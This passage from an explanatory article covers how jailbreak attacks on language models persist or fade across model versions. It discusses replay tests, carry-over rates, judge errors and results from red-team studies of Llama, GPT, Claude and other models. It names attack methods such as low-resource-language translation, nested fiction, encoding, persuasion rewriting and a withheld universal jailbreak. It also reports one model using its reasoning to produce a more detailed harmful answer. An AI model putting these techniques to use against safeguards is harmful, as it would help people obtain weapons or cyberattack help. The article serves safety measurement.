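The overall rates don't show how often these models help with dangerous requests in general. After a pilot, the team chose substances for which the models sometimes refused and sometimes complied. That is sensible for measuring a change, but it makes the starting rate artificial. All three models are also the smaller, cheaper ones in their families.

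Knowledge at Wharton's *How Basic Persuasion Can Bypass AI Safeguards* presents the smaller effect as good news about newer models. Meincke and colleagues point out that the earlier study used both a weaker model and an easier request, the insult. But the drug prompts alone had raised compliance by 38 points in 2025, so the insult can't account for most of the drop to 16 points. Greater resistance in the newer models is a likely reason, although the substances and the wording changed too.

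These experiments suggest that some of the same tactics work on both people and models. Meincke and colleagues suggest that models learn to respond this way from human writing, in which people defer to experts and return favours, and that training on human ratings then rewards polite cooperation. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments didn't test it.

Language models differ from people as targets, even when similar tricks work on both. The 2026 design depended on asking the same model the same question 500 times, with no earlier attempt affecting the next, which would be impossible with one person. The reasoning models' intermediate steps sometimes identified a user's attempt at flattery, but a model starts the next conversation without that observation unless the app has saved it. A person who notices flattery may still be wary of the same stranger the next day.

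### The monoculture argument

Computer security researchers worried about identical targets long before language models. In *monoculture on the back of the envelope*, Geer says the computer scientist Stephanie Forrest was probably the first to use the word "monoculture" in this context, in 1997. The comparison is with farming, where a disease that kills one plant can destroy a whole field of the same crop.

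*CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) gives the best-known version of the argument, applied to Microsoft's dominance of personal computing. Windows made up 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002. Worms such as Slammer could spread quickly because nearly all computers shared the same flaws, so an attack that worked on one machine would probably work on the next. Geer and colleagues call this "cascade failure".

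*CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly* distinguishes shared flaws from random faults. A spare machine is good protection against random faults because it probably won't break down at the same moment as the first. But an attack that exploits a flaw all the machines share can disable the spare as well, so the report recommends using more than one kind of system. The trade association that published the report had long campaigned against Microsoft's market power, and its political conclusions go well beyond this point, but the distinction doesn't depend on them.

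It applies directly to language models. A company that runs a hundred copies of one model is no safer from a jailbreak than a company that runs one. The cascade is less relevant because the Slammer worm spread by itself, whereas a jailbreak typically reaches new users because people pass it on.

Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, offer a way to measure how far a group of models shares its weaknesses. For a group of $M$ models, they find the smallest number $k$ of different attacks that together defeat a chosen share of the group, and calculate

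$$\text{SAR} = \frac{k}{M}$$

A low value means that a few attacks are enough. If one attack defeats all of 20 models, the value is 0.05. If each model needs its own attack, it is 1. Identical copies are the extreme case, since any input that defeats one defeats them all. (The definition assumes that a model always gives the same response to the same input. With random sampling, the copies share a success probability instead.)

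Different models can also move towards this extreme. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues trained 20 varied image classifiers on labels produced by a single "teacher" model. Afterwards, fewer distinct attacks were enough to defeat 85% of the group, even though the classifiers were individually about as easy to attack as before. Testing each model's attack success rate would have missed the change. The estimated number of distinct attacks needed was also lower for groups of language models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 or of a Claude model than for the models they started from.

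### One algorithm for many decisions

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that when many employers or lenders rely on the same algorithm, their decisions can become worse overall, even if the algorithm is more accurate than the alternative for each of them alone. This can happen without an attack or sudden shock. The result concerns the quality of ordinary decisions, so it has little bearing on jailbreaks, but it shows that a component can be the best choice for each user and still leave them all worse off when everyone chooses it.

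A more relevant question is whether systems that share a component fail in the same cases. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, 2022) found that sharing training data reliably caused different systems to give the same individuals bad outcomes. Sharing a foundation model (a general model that developers adapt to particular tasks) had mixed effects that depended on how developers adapted it. This fits the finding that changing the system prompt can greatly raise or lower the success of the same jailbreak.

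The number of successful jailbreaks isn't fixed, and a shared weakness can increase it, so one defence of algorithmic monoculture in hiring doesn't apply to jailbreaks. Critics of monoculture fear that a person whom one hiring algorithm rejects will be rejected everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people end up without one whether employers use one algorithm or many.

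They also argue that when all outcomes depend on one algorithm, its faults may be easier to detect and remove, and this argument does apply to language models. Users of a model are all exposed to the same attack because its copies are identical, but this also lets the developer repair every copy at once, which nobody can do with a human population. UC San Diego Health had to present its lessons to thousands of people individually, and most of them closed the page.

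### Which contrast holds

Some human biases have outlasted every attempt to train people out of them, while a developer can replace a model within months and change the classifiers around it sooner. A particular weakness in a model may well not last as long as a particular kind of fraud, so permanence is the wrong way to describe the difference between models and people.

Users of a model version share identical copies of its weights, an attack does not change those weights, and an attacker can start again from the same point as often as the provider allows. People do not exist in identical copies and cannot be reset to an earlier state. The difference in learning is only one of degree, because people remember deceptions but often gain little protection against the next one.

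## How persistence is measured

A researcher can test whether an attack persists by saving it, sending the same text again months later and comparing the results. Researchers study persistence in four main ways. Three follow known attacks over time, and the fourth looks for new ones.

| Design | What stays fixed | What changes | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay on successive snapshots | Attacks, settings and judge | The model version | Whether known attacks work on a newer version |
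| Replay at intervals on one alias | Attacks, settings, judge and model name | The date, and anything the provider changes behind the name | When resistance changed for customers, but not why |
| Tracking public circulation | Only the text of each prompt | Models, users and websites | How long people keep sharing an attack |
| Fresh search on the current system | The search method and its budget | The attacks | How much time or money a new attack costs |

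### Replaying known attacks on successive snapshots

In a replay test, a researcher runs a fixed set of known attacks on a later version of a model, or on the same model at a later date. *Robustness Over Time* (Liu, Cong and colleagues, 2023, since extended to newer models) compared ten dated snapshots of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o from 2023 and 2024. The study used jailbreaks from three automated methods, with GPT-4 as the judge, and ran each test three times at temperature zero.

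Two of these methods normally use the target's own responses to refine a prompt. If a tester reruns such a method on each version of the model, instead of reusing the prompts from a single run, each version faces different attacks and the test becomes partly a search for new attacks.

Liu and colleagues also sent each harmful request without a jailbreak, which gave them a baseline. They define the performance drop rate as

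$$\text{PDR} = \frac{\text{CTS} - \text{RTS}}{\text{CTS}}$$

For jailbreaks, CTS is the share of plain harmful requests that the model refuses, and RTS is the share it refuses when a jailbreak accompanies them. The relative drop from CTS to RTS can be misleading. A version that refuses 54% of plain requests and 50% of jailbreaks has a drop of 7%, while a much safer version that refuses 95% of plain requests and 80% of jailbreaks has a drop of 16%. Low refusal rates on plain requests do occur in practice: the June 2023 snapshot of GPT-4 refused only 53.7% of them. Liu and colleagues advise against using the relative drop alone.

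Dated snapshots are useful mainly because they let a tester run the old and new versions on the same day with the same judge, as long as both are in service. After the provider shuts down the old version, the tester can no longer run it, but a tester who saved its responses can still have a new judge score them along with the new version's responses.

### Replaying attacks at intervals on one alias

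Many customers want to know whether the service they use today is still vulnerable, whichever model version it runs. A tester can find out by sending the same attacks to one alias every week.

Liu and colleagues did this with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from late January 2024. They didn't have time to repeat the jailbreaks, so they used misclassification attacks, which slightly alter a text so that the model mislabels it. The GPT-3.5 scores shifted sharply between 12 and 19 February because, according to OpenAI's release notes, the alias had moved from the June 2023 snapshot to the January 2024 one on 16 February. Without those notes, the team could have detected the change but not identified its cause.

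Providers don't always publish such notes. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitored 189 endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a particular model) every hour for more than four months. They sent the single letter "x", requested one token and recorded the probabilities that the service reported for the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary slightly even when nothing has changed, so the team flagged a change only if the averages moved far more than usual for that endpoint.

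They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints at seven of the ten providers, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. None was on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. All but three affected open-weight models, whose users might expect more stability because anyone can download the weights. The changes remain "suspected" because no provider confirmed one, though two replied that they couldn't share details.

The method can't distinguish new weights from new hardware or software, and either could affect a replay test. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at their peak and went undetected for weeks. Replay tests run during that period might have measured the effects of those bugs.

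The 2025 method also requires a service that reports token probabilities, and most don't. The 2026 method uses only the text of the response. It looks for prompts for which two tokens are almost equally likely to come first, so that a tiny change to the model changes which one is more likely. *You've Changed* (2025) also detects changes from generated text, but doesn't identify their cause.

A replay test on an alias should include this kind of check. But a new safety classifier that blocks only harmful requests would probably not affect the response to a harmless letter, so getting the same response doesn't prove that the safeguards are unchanged.

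### Tracking how long prompts circulate

Most jailbreak datasets have no dates, so they can't be used to study persistence. For their detector study, Piet and colleagues instead used archived copies of JailbreakChat, a public website where people shared exploits. The archived copies show which prompts were on the site on a given day.

The time between a prompt's first and last appearance measures how long the site listed it, which may differ greatly from how long it worked. A prompt can stay on a page for months after it stops working because nobody removes it. It can also disappear while it still works, for example because the site closes. If a prompt is still listed when the study ends, the researcher knows only the minimum time it circulated.

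To find out how long an attack works in public, a researcher would have to combine these dates with replay tests on the models people were using at the time. Even without such tests, circulation data show what people chose to share, which is an advantage over laboratory attacks.

### Searching for new attacks

In a fresh search, testers look for new attacks on the current system and measure how much time or money it takes to find one. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) describes an automated search in which an attacker model, without a human expert, found failures in three Claude models within days. On matched attacks, resistance rose from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 and then mostly fell back with Fable 5.1. The study used matched attacks because Fable 5.1 faced only half as many families of attack, which made comparing raw failure counts unfair.

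The result of a fresh search also depends on the searcher. If attacker models improve over a year, attacks will become easier to find even if the target hasn't changed. Testers can keep the same searcher for comparison, but it will gradually become less representative of real attackers.

A replay score can fall without new attacks becoming harder to find. Suppose a developer collects 200 known attacks and trains the next version to refuse all of them, so the replay score falls to zero. A red team that needed ten hours to find an attack on the old version may still need ten hours on the new one, because the training covered 200 inputs and the team can try any others.

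The score can fall even if the developer does nothing about the attacks. Testers choose attacks that worked on the old version, and some of those attacks depend on details of its weights. The new version may have just as many weaknesses elsewhere. Testers could check this by collecting attacks on the new version and replaying them on the old one. If success falls by a similar amount in both directions, most of the apparent improvement comes from how the testers collected the attacks.

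A replay test is much more informative when an old attack succeeds, because it shows that an attacker can reuse that attack with almost no effort instead of searching for a new one. If all the old attacks fail, a new one could still be easy or hard to find.

### The carry-over rate

The carry-over rate is the share of the attacks that worked on the old version that still work on the new one:

$$\text{carry-over rate} = \frac{\text{attacks that work on both versions}}{\text{attacks that worked on the old version}}$$

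Suppose a tester tries 200 attacks on the old and new versions of a model, and 120 work on the old version, 30 on the new one, and 22 on both.

| | Works on new version | Fails on new version | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Worked on old version** | 22 | 98 | 120 |
| **Failed on old version** | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| **Total** | 30 | 170 | 200 |

The attack success rate falls from 60% to 15%. Of the 120 attacks that worked on the old version, 22 still work on the new one, a carry-over rate of 18%. Eight other attacks work only on the new version, so it is worse at resisting those even though it is much better overall. Neither the carry-over rate nor the number of newly successful attacks can be calculated from the two success rates alone. The same fall could occur with a carry-over rate of 25%, if all 30 attacks that work on the new version had worked before, or of zero, if none of them had.

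The eight new successes may matter more than one would expect from their number, because they are easy to miss. A developer who patches only the attacks that worked on the old version will have no reason to look at them, and a tester who discards failed attacks before the next release won't find them.

Some apparent changes between two versions of a model could be noise. Suppose a tester tries 200 attacks once each on the same snapshot on two different days, and every attack has a 60% chance of working on each try. About 120 attacks work on the first day. On the second, about 72 of those work again, along with about 48 of the 80 that had failed. The carry-over rate is 60% and there are 48 "newly successful" attacks, although the model hasn't changed. Testers should therefore replay the attacks on the old version twice before comparing it with the new one.

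Responses to the same prompt can vary widely. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) reports judge scores for ten responses to each prompt. For most prompts, all ten responses got the same score, but for nearly one in five, the scores included both the lowest and the highest possible.

The number of attacks also limits precision. With 22 successes out of 120, a 95% confidence interval for the carry-over rate runs from about 12% to 26%. That interval assumes the attacks are independent, so the uncertainty is larger if the 200 attacks are 20 variants each of ten ideas.

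### Judges that count the wrong responses

The judge that needs the least compute is a list of refusal phrases. If a response contains none of them, the judge counts the attack as successful, even if the response is useless.

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of judge matters. They ran eight attacks on three small open-weight models (Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B) using 50 harmful requests. They compared keyword matching with a trained classifier and a larger Qwen3 model, which used a rubric to check for refusal and rate how specific and convincing each response was. In a separate test without jailbreaks, they had Llama 2-7B respond to each request 100 times and counted a request as a success if at least one response passed.

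| Test | Keyword matching | Trained classifier | Rubric judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource-language attack | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Nested-fiction attack | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Average of all eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |
| Unchanged requests, 100 responses each | 100% | 80% | 50% |

The low-resource-language attack translates a request into a language that is rare in training data and translates the response back. It ranked first of the eight under keyword matching and last under the rubric judge. The team read the 50 responses selected from Vicuna and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. These responses contained no refusal phrases, so keyword matching counted them as successes.

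The classifier scored the low-resource-language attack far higher than the rubric judge did and the nested-fiction attack far lower, so no single correction could convert one judge's results into the other's.

Nguyen and colleagues didn't validate the rubric judge against independent human labels, so the true rate may not be 2.7%. In an informal reading of the repeated responses, the success rate was about 42%, fairly close to the rubric judge's 50%. The models are small and the team didn't repeat the whole experiment, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere. Keyword matching fails whatever the exact figures are, since repeating a request in English is plainly not a harmful answer.

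Misclassified refusals could easily distort a persistence study. If a new model version declines by suggesting a safer topic instead of apologising, keyword matching may falsely show a rise in successful attacks.

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six published judges with human labels on two datasets, of 400 and 330 request–response pairs. The second contains no refusals, which makes it harder. JADES, which splits a request into weighted sub-questions and scores each one, did best, with accuracies of 92.3% on the first dataset and 95.2% on the second. Its false positive rates (the share of failed attacks it counted as successful) were 5.8% and 3.9%. StrongREJECT, whose rubric Nguyen and colleagues borrowed, had accuracies of 89.5% and 93.0%.

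The JailbreakBench judge, which gives a single overall verdict, was 85.5% accurate on the harder dataset. But its precision was only 64.7%, so more than a third of the successes it counted were false. Mu's figures imply that it counted 85 successes where people counted 73, with 30 false successes and 18 real ones missed. This gives a success rate of 26% instead of 22%, which looks acceptable only because the errors partly cancel out. They wouldn't cancel out in a carry-over rate, which depends on exactly which attacks succeeded.

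Mu's results may be biased toward two of the six judges, JADES and one other. The team behind each judge also created one of the datasets, and may have built the same idea of success into both. However, JADES also did best on the other team's dataset, which makes its lead more convincing.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports a much worse result. Its audit of four judges, with 6,642 human labels, found accuracy only slightly better than chance on responses to attacks. The team labelled only responses that a version of StrongREJECT had already flagged as harmful, which left out the easy refusals that most judges get right. This selection is probably the main reason the result is worse. People rated only 1,437 of the flagged responses harmful, so a single flagged response is weak evidence of a successful attack. The audit doesn't show that judges perform close to chance on all responses.

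A judge can also make different errors on different versions. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show that the expected success rate is

$$\text{measured rate} = \text{TPR} \cdot \alpha + \text{FPR} \cdot (1-\alpha)$$

where $\alpha$ is the true rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR is its false positive rate. In their example, two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each. With a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16%, the first system's measured rate is 46%. With 90% and 30%, the second's is 60%. If these were successive versions of one model, a tester would report that it had become less safe.

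A change in writing style may be enough to cause such an error. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found that restyling responses raised a judge's miss rate on harmful ones by up to 24 percentage points. New versions of a model often write differently from old ones, so testers need to check the judge against human labels for each version.

### Unequal numbers of tries

An attack is more likely to succeed at least once when it is tried more often, so success rates for two versions of a model are comparable only if both were tested with the same number of tries. If an attack works 2% of the time on both versions, and a tester makes 50 tries on the old version and one on the new, the expected rate of at least one success falls from 64% to 2% even though the versions are equally vulnerable.

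Some published comparisons are flawed because one attack had more tries than the other. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a 2023 study that reported a success rate of 89% for its own attack and 31% for an established one on the same model. The study used the best of 392 responses per request for the new attack but only a single response for the established one. In their own test, Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B at a high temperature 50 times, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. In an earlier study, the strongest of 17 jailbreaks reached 88% on that model with about 50 tries, though a different judge scored the responses.

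Extra tries also give the judge more chances to be wrong. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that if a judge wrongly counts 1% of failed responses as successes, it would count 39.5% of requests as successes after 50 tries each, even if every response was harmless. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the attack that relied most on repeated sampling had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after correction for false positives. Waiting for several flagged responses, instead of stopping at the first, makes a false success less likely.

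Counting responses doesn't fully equalise effort, because some attacks use other models to write or select prompts. When Nguyen and colleagues limited two attacks on Vicuna to five responses per request, the success rate of a rewriting attack fell from 64% to 16%, while that of the nested-fiction attack rose from 32% to 66%. The rewriting attack not only lost most of its responses but also went from five separate searches to one, so the response limit alone may not explain the reversal.

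### Public attacks and missing classifiers

Once an attack is public, later models may be trained on its text, or a developer may train a model specifically to refuse it. The replay score then falls for the published wording, even though a reworded version may still work. Liu and colleagues suspect that OpenAI optimised GPT-4o against well-known jailbreaks, though they had no direct evidence. A tester can reduce the problem by keeping some attacks private and comparing their carry-over rate with that of the public ones, but attacks sent to a provider's own service are never completely private because the provider can log them.

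Researchers also need to check that the requests they test are harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues found that many of the 160 "harmful" requests in their test were innocuous, including one that asked for tips on using adult dating apps. A model that answers such a question hasn't failed, and counting the answer as a successful attack makes a weakness seem to persist where none exists.

Researchers usually test through an API because it lets them automate thousands of requests. An attack that works there may still fail in the consumer app, which has its own system prompt and classifiers. If a provider adds a classifier to its API between two tests, the success rate may fall sharply while the model's weights remain as vulnerable as before. API users are then better protected, but the drop isn't evidence that the model has changed.

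Account suspensions can also interrupt a test. *A Coin Flip for Safety* avoided commercial models partly because harmful requests often led to suspensions. If a provider suspends an account halfway through a replay, the tester should report the remaining attacks as untested, because counting them as failures would lower the carry-over rate.

### What a persistence claim should report

Nguyen and colleagues propose a detailed record that would let others reproduce an attack success rate. The minimum record needed to support a claim about persistence is shorter.

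| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Snapshot | The exact version tested each time, or that the name was an alias |
| Date | When each test took place, and any change detected in between |
| Interface | API or consumer app, with the system prompt and known classifiers |
| Judge | Its version, its definition of success and its error rates on each model version |
| Tries | Tries per attack, temperature, stopping rule and whether each try used a new session |
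| Attack set | Where the attacks came from, how the tester selected them and whether they were public |
| Uncertainty | A confidence interval, and the result of replaying the attacks on an unchanged version |

For the invented example of 200 attacks, a tester could report all this in a short paragraph. The tester would name both snapshots and state that both were tested on the same day through the API, with ten tries per attack in new sessions. The tester would also describe the judge and its agreement with human labels for each version. The results would show that 120 attacks succeeded on the old version and 30 on the new one. Of those 30, 22 had carried over from the old version (18% of the 120, with an interval of 12% to 26%) and eight were newly successful. The tester would report the carry-over rate from a second run on the old snapshot alongside these results.

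## Whether known attacks survive new model versions

People were already sharing jailbreak prompts on public websites in early 2023, and Shen and colleagues collected some from several platforms for a study first released that year. Old public prompts are a useful test of newer models because an attacker can copy them for free.

### Prompts from 2023 on later Llama models

In *JailbreakRadar*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 17 jailbreaks on nine models, using 160 forbidden requests from 16 categories and GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. Three of the jailbreaks were the human-written prompts with the most votes on JailbreakChat. Three of the models were successive versions of Meta's Llama of similar size, so the results show how well each attack worked from one version to the next.

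| Attack | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written prompts (average of three) | 16% | 1% | 0% |
| Translation into a low-resource language | 8% | 14% | 21% |
| Encoding combined with other tricks | 6% | 15% | 21% |
| Prompts rewritten in response to feedback | 48% | 46% | 41% |
| Tree search over rewritten prompts | 44% | 47% | 43% |
| Most successful of the 17 methods | 88% | 88% | 55% |
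| No jailbreak | 31% | 39% | 39% |

The human-written prompts, the translation and the encoding use fixed templates, so the attacks were the same for all three versions. The human-written prompts stopped working altogether. The translation and encoding attacks became more successful, though from a low starting point. Chu and colleagues suggest that more capable models can understand disguised requests that weaker ones cannot. The translation attack fits this explanation, since it succeeded on 76% of requests against GPT-4 and 18% against Vicuna, a small open model.

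The other methods adapt their prompts to each target, so using them is closer to searching for a new attack each time. Rewriting and tree search were almost as effective against Llama 3.1 as against Llama 2.

Age alone didn't make the human-written prompts ineffective. One of the three succeeded on every request against DeepSeek-V3, the newest of the nine models, compared with 62% of requests against GPT-4 and none against Llama 3.

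On Llama 3.1, the old jailbreak prompts made attacks less successful. The model answered 39% of the requests when asked plainly but none when the request came with one of the human-written prompts. It answered all requests about adult content without a jailbreak and none with any of the three jailbreaks. The wording of the jailbreak must have caused those refusals, because the question was the same. Chu and colleagues think the Llama 3 models contain some internal rule for rejecting well-known prompts. This is plausible, but the test can't show how Meta achieved it.

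In a separate test, the team took prompts that nine methods had produced for Vicuna and ran them unchanged on the other models. The average success rate was 28% on each of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. Between Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, one method's success rate fell from 39% to 29%, while another's rose from 21% to 35%.

Most of the successes in this flat average came from mild requests that models tend to answer anyway, so the average doesn't show that dangerous attacks survived. For requests about physical harm, the success rate was 3% on Llama 2 and zero on both later versions.

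### OpenAI's snapshots from 2023 and 2024

Liu and colleagues compared more versions, from three developers, and tested two other kinds of attack alongside jailbreaks. One was the misclassification attack described earlier. In the other, which they call a hallucination test, the model must choose between a correct answer and a made-up one.

For misclassification, the clean score is the share of unaltered cases the model labels correctly, and the robust score is the share it labels correctly when the attack alters the text or the instructions. The table shows both scores for a test in which GPT-3.5 labelled film reviews as positive or negative and the attack altered only the instructions.

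| GPT-3.5 snapshot | Clean score | Robust score | Performance drop | Resistance to jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 (v0613) | 87.4% | 55.6% | 36% | Weaker |
| November 2023 (v1106) | 18.9% | 3.8% | 80% | Strongest |
| January 2024 (v0125) | 74.2% | 43.0% | 42% | Weaker |

The November snapshot refused more harmful requests than any other, both with and without jailbreaks, but was by far the worst at judging film reviews. It scored below the roughly 50% that guessing would give, so poor judgment alone can't explain the result. Liu and colleagues read its outputs and found that it often ignored the required response format. Some of its apparent weakness to attack was therefore a general failure to follow instructions.

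The next snapshot after v1106, from January 2024, was easier to jailbreak again, so customers who had tested v1106 could not safely assume that its successor was at least as safe.

Liu and colleagues suspect that safety systems OpenAI introduced with v1106 made it harder to jailbreak but worse at other tasks. They couldn't examine OpenAI's training, so they tested the idea by further training an open model, Qwen2 7B, on about 20,000 safety examples. The model became better at refusing harmful requests under all the jailbreak methods tested, but its scores fell on three classification tests. The experiment shows that safety training can cause such a trade-off, but it can't confirm that this happened to GPT-3.5.

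GPT-4 didn't improve steadily either. Of its four snapshots, the one from January 2024 best resisted all three jailbreak methods. The next one, from April 2024, did worst against a method that mutates human-written prompts and on most of the classification tests. The June 2023 snapshot, the default for customers who hadn't chosen a version, was weakest against the other two methods.

The newest of the three GPT-4o snapshots was the best at resisting jailbreaks, but it was no better at resisting misclassification attacks and was the worst at telling accurate summaries from made-up ones.

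The team's weekly tests left out jailbreaks, so they can't show when resistance to jailbreaks changed. When the GPT-3.5 alias moved to the January 2024 snapshot, scores fell on three of the five classification tests and improved somewhat on the other two. (One passage of the article dates this change to February 2023, but a footnote and the start of the weekly tests place it in February 2024.) GPT-4's scores barely changed during the weekly tests.

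### Open models and two conflicting measurements

The results for open models depend heavily on what the judge counts as a refusal. In the jailbreak tests by Liu and colleagues, every Llama model of the smallest size had a clean score close to 100%, including the original Llama 7B, which Meta released without safety training. Since that model had not been trained to refuse harmful requests, it more likely produced text too incoherent for the judge to count as harmful. This could also explain why the base Llama 2 7B resisted all three jailbreak methods better than the version Meta trained for chat and safety.

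Comparing the chat versions with each other makes more sense. Liu and colleagues found that Llama 3 was weaker than Llama 2 against mutated prompts but stronger against rewriting and tree search. Chu and colleagues tested the same two models with the same three methods and the same requests. They also found Llama 3 stronger against rewriting, but they got opposite results for the other two methods, with Llama 3 stronger against mutated prompts and slightly weaker against tree search.

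The studies disagree even more about plain requests. Chu and colleagues found that Llama 2 gave a harmful answer to 31% of them, while Liu and colleagues found that it did so for almost none. The two teams share several members, so one would expect similar methods. A difference of a few points between two versions of a model therefore means little until someone has reproduced it.

Alibaba's Qwen models show that a new version can refuse plain harmful requests better without resisting jailbreaks better. At the smallest size, newer versions improved at both. At 32 billion parameters, Qwen3 refused the most plain requests of any version but resisted jailbreaks less well than its predecessors, so a developer who tested only plain requests would have missed the decline.

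### Lower success under a stricter judge

In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 11 jailbreak methods on four Llama and eight GPT models, using 60 harmful requests. Success rates generally fell as the models got newer, and the trend was clearest within each model family.

The judge counts an attack as successful only if the response completely answers the original question. The first version uses several model calls per response. The large comparison used a smaller model trained to imitate that version. The smaller judge matched human labels on 95% of 330 responses, a set that left out obvious refusals.

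Huang and colleagues also tested the judging method from *JailbreakRadar* on these responses. It recognised nearly all the real successes, but only 24% of the responses it counted as successful were. They ran it with a smaller model than Chu and colleagues had used, so the original judge may have been more accurate. Still, the success rates in *JailbreakRadar* are probably too high. Because the judge tends to overcount successes, the paper's success rates of zero for the human-written prompts on Llama 3.1 are more convincing.

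The downward trend in *JailMeter* could have causes other than better safeguards. *JailMeter* used Llama 2 7B or GPT-4o mini when a method needed a model to help write its prompts, so some prompts may depend on details of those older models.

The other possible cause is model size. Huang and colleagues found that jailbreaks sometimes succeeded less often on smaller models because those models couldn't follow the complicated instructions and gave muddled answers. A low success rate on such a model doesn't show that its safety training is good, and a more capable successor could be easier to jailbreak.

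### One prompt on 23 models

In September 2025, a researcher generating data to train monitors for AI agents realised that one of the prompts could be turned into a universal jailbreak. Within about three days, the jailbreak worked on three of the four leading models the researcher tried, with no changes for individual models.

The researcher refined the prompt over the following days and later ran it on 23 models from seven providers, including some released in 2026. The test used 179 requests for help with weapons or cyberattacks. Where possible, the researcher tested each model both with reasoning on and with it off or at its minimum.

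| Model | Success without reasoning | Success with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | Not tested |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 99.4% | 23.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 20% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | About 100% | Not tested |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 0% | 0% |

The prompt had stopped working on Anthropic's newer models. Classifiers may be part of the reason, since about half the requests to Opus and Sonnet returned empty responses, which likely means they were blocked. But Haiku 4.5 returned no empty responses and the prompt still never succeeded, which suggests that the model itself had learned to refuse. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a classifier could return a short refusal instead of an empty response.

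Opus 4.6 answered 15 of the 179 requests without the jailbreak, mostly describing the material as public knowledge, and none with it. Llama 3.1 had responded similarly to the prompts from 2023.

Switching on reasoning made the same prompt far less reliable against Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. At least 86% of Kimi K3's reasoning traces included an explicit statement that the prompt was a jailbreak attempt. But Gemini 2.5 Pro became less safe with reasoning, using the extra steps to work out a more detailed harmful answer.

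Meta's results changed greatly between Llama 4 Maverick and Muse Spark 1.1. The service blocked 114 of the 179 jailbreak requests to Muse Spark without reasoning and all of them with reasoning. The difference between the two models' results is probably due more to the safeguards around them than to their weights.

Other providers' models remained vulnerable. The prompt worked almost every time on all the DeepSeek models. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 26 of the 29 cyberattack requests without reasoning and 19 with it, although it was much more resistant in other categories.

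Some of xAI's Grok models may have become safer without a change of version. In late 2025, Grok 4 was among the models on which the prompt worked most reliably, but Grok models resisted it much better in later tests. The researcher suspects that xAI added safeguards to existing models, but the company hasn't confirmed this. Someone who compared only the later results would have wrongly concluded that Grok 4 had always resisted this attack.

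All these figures come from a single run, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the only judge. A response counted as a success only if it received the highest possible score, so a partly useful answer, such as one Grok 4.5 gave to a cyberattack request, counted as a failure. This strict threshold makes the high success rates more convincing, but it makes the zeros less convincing because they may hide partly useful answers.

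Zero successes in 179 single tries is also compatible with a true success rate of 1%. At that rate, an attacker who repeated a request 100 times would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

The researcher began reporting the prompt to developers in September 2025 but hasn't released it publicly, so outsiders can't repeat the test. Some developers may have trained later models specifically against this prompt. If so, the zeros show only that they fixed one attack.

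### A newer Claude model that did worse

The automated search described earlier, in which resistance improved with Fable 5 and then mostly fell back with Fable 5.1, comes from Franco's *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026). He used 7,826 harmful requests and ran two attack families against all three Claude models. One was tree search, and the other rewrote each request once in more persuasive terms, without feedback from the target.

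| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, both families | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Tree search, answered attempts only | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| Persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Persuasion, answered attempts only | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |
| Share of attempts answered | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |

An attempt counts as answered if the model returned any text. Fable 5 returned nothing for 44% of attempts, which explains most of its advantage over the other two models under tree search. On the attempts Fable 5 answered, tree search succeeded almost as often as it did against Opus 4.8.

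Persuasion is different because Fable 5 resisted it far better than Fable 5.1 even when both models responded. Different response rates therefore can't explain the result.

Five models from five companies judged the responses, and an attack counted as successful only if at least four agreed. The judges varied widely in strictness. GPT-6 Astra Pro labeled 66.5% of the responses it reviewed as harmful, compared with 20.0% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

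Of the three models, Fable 5 had the lowest attack success rate regardless of how many votes were required. Opus 4.8 had the highest when one or two votes were required, and Fable 5.1 had the highest when three or more were required.

Franco reports 15,652 attempts per model but no confidence intervals. If the attempts were independent, the 95% interval would be about 2.5% to 3.0% for Fable 5 and 7.8% to 8.6% for Fable 5.1, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

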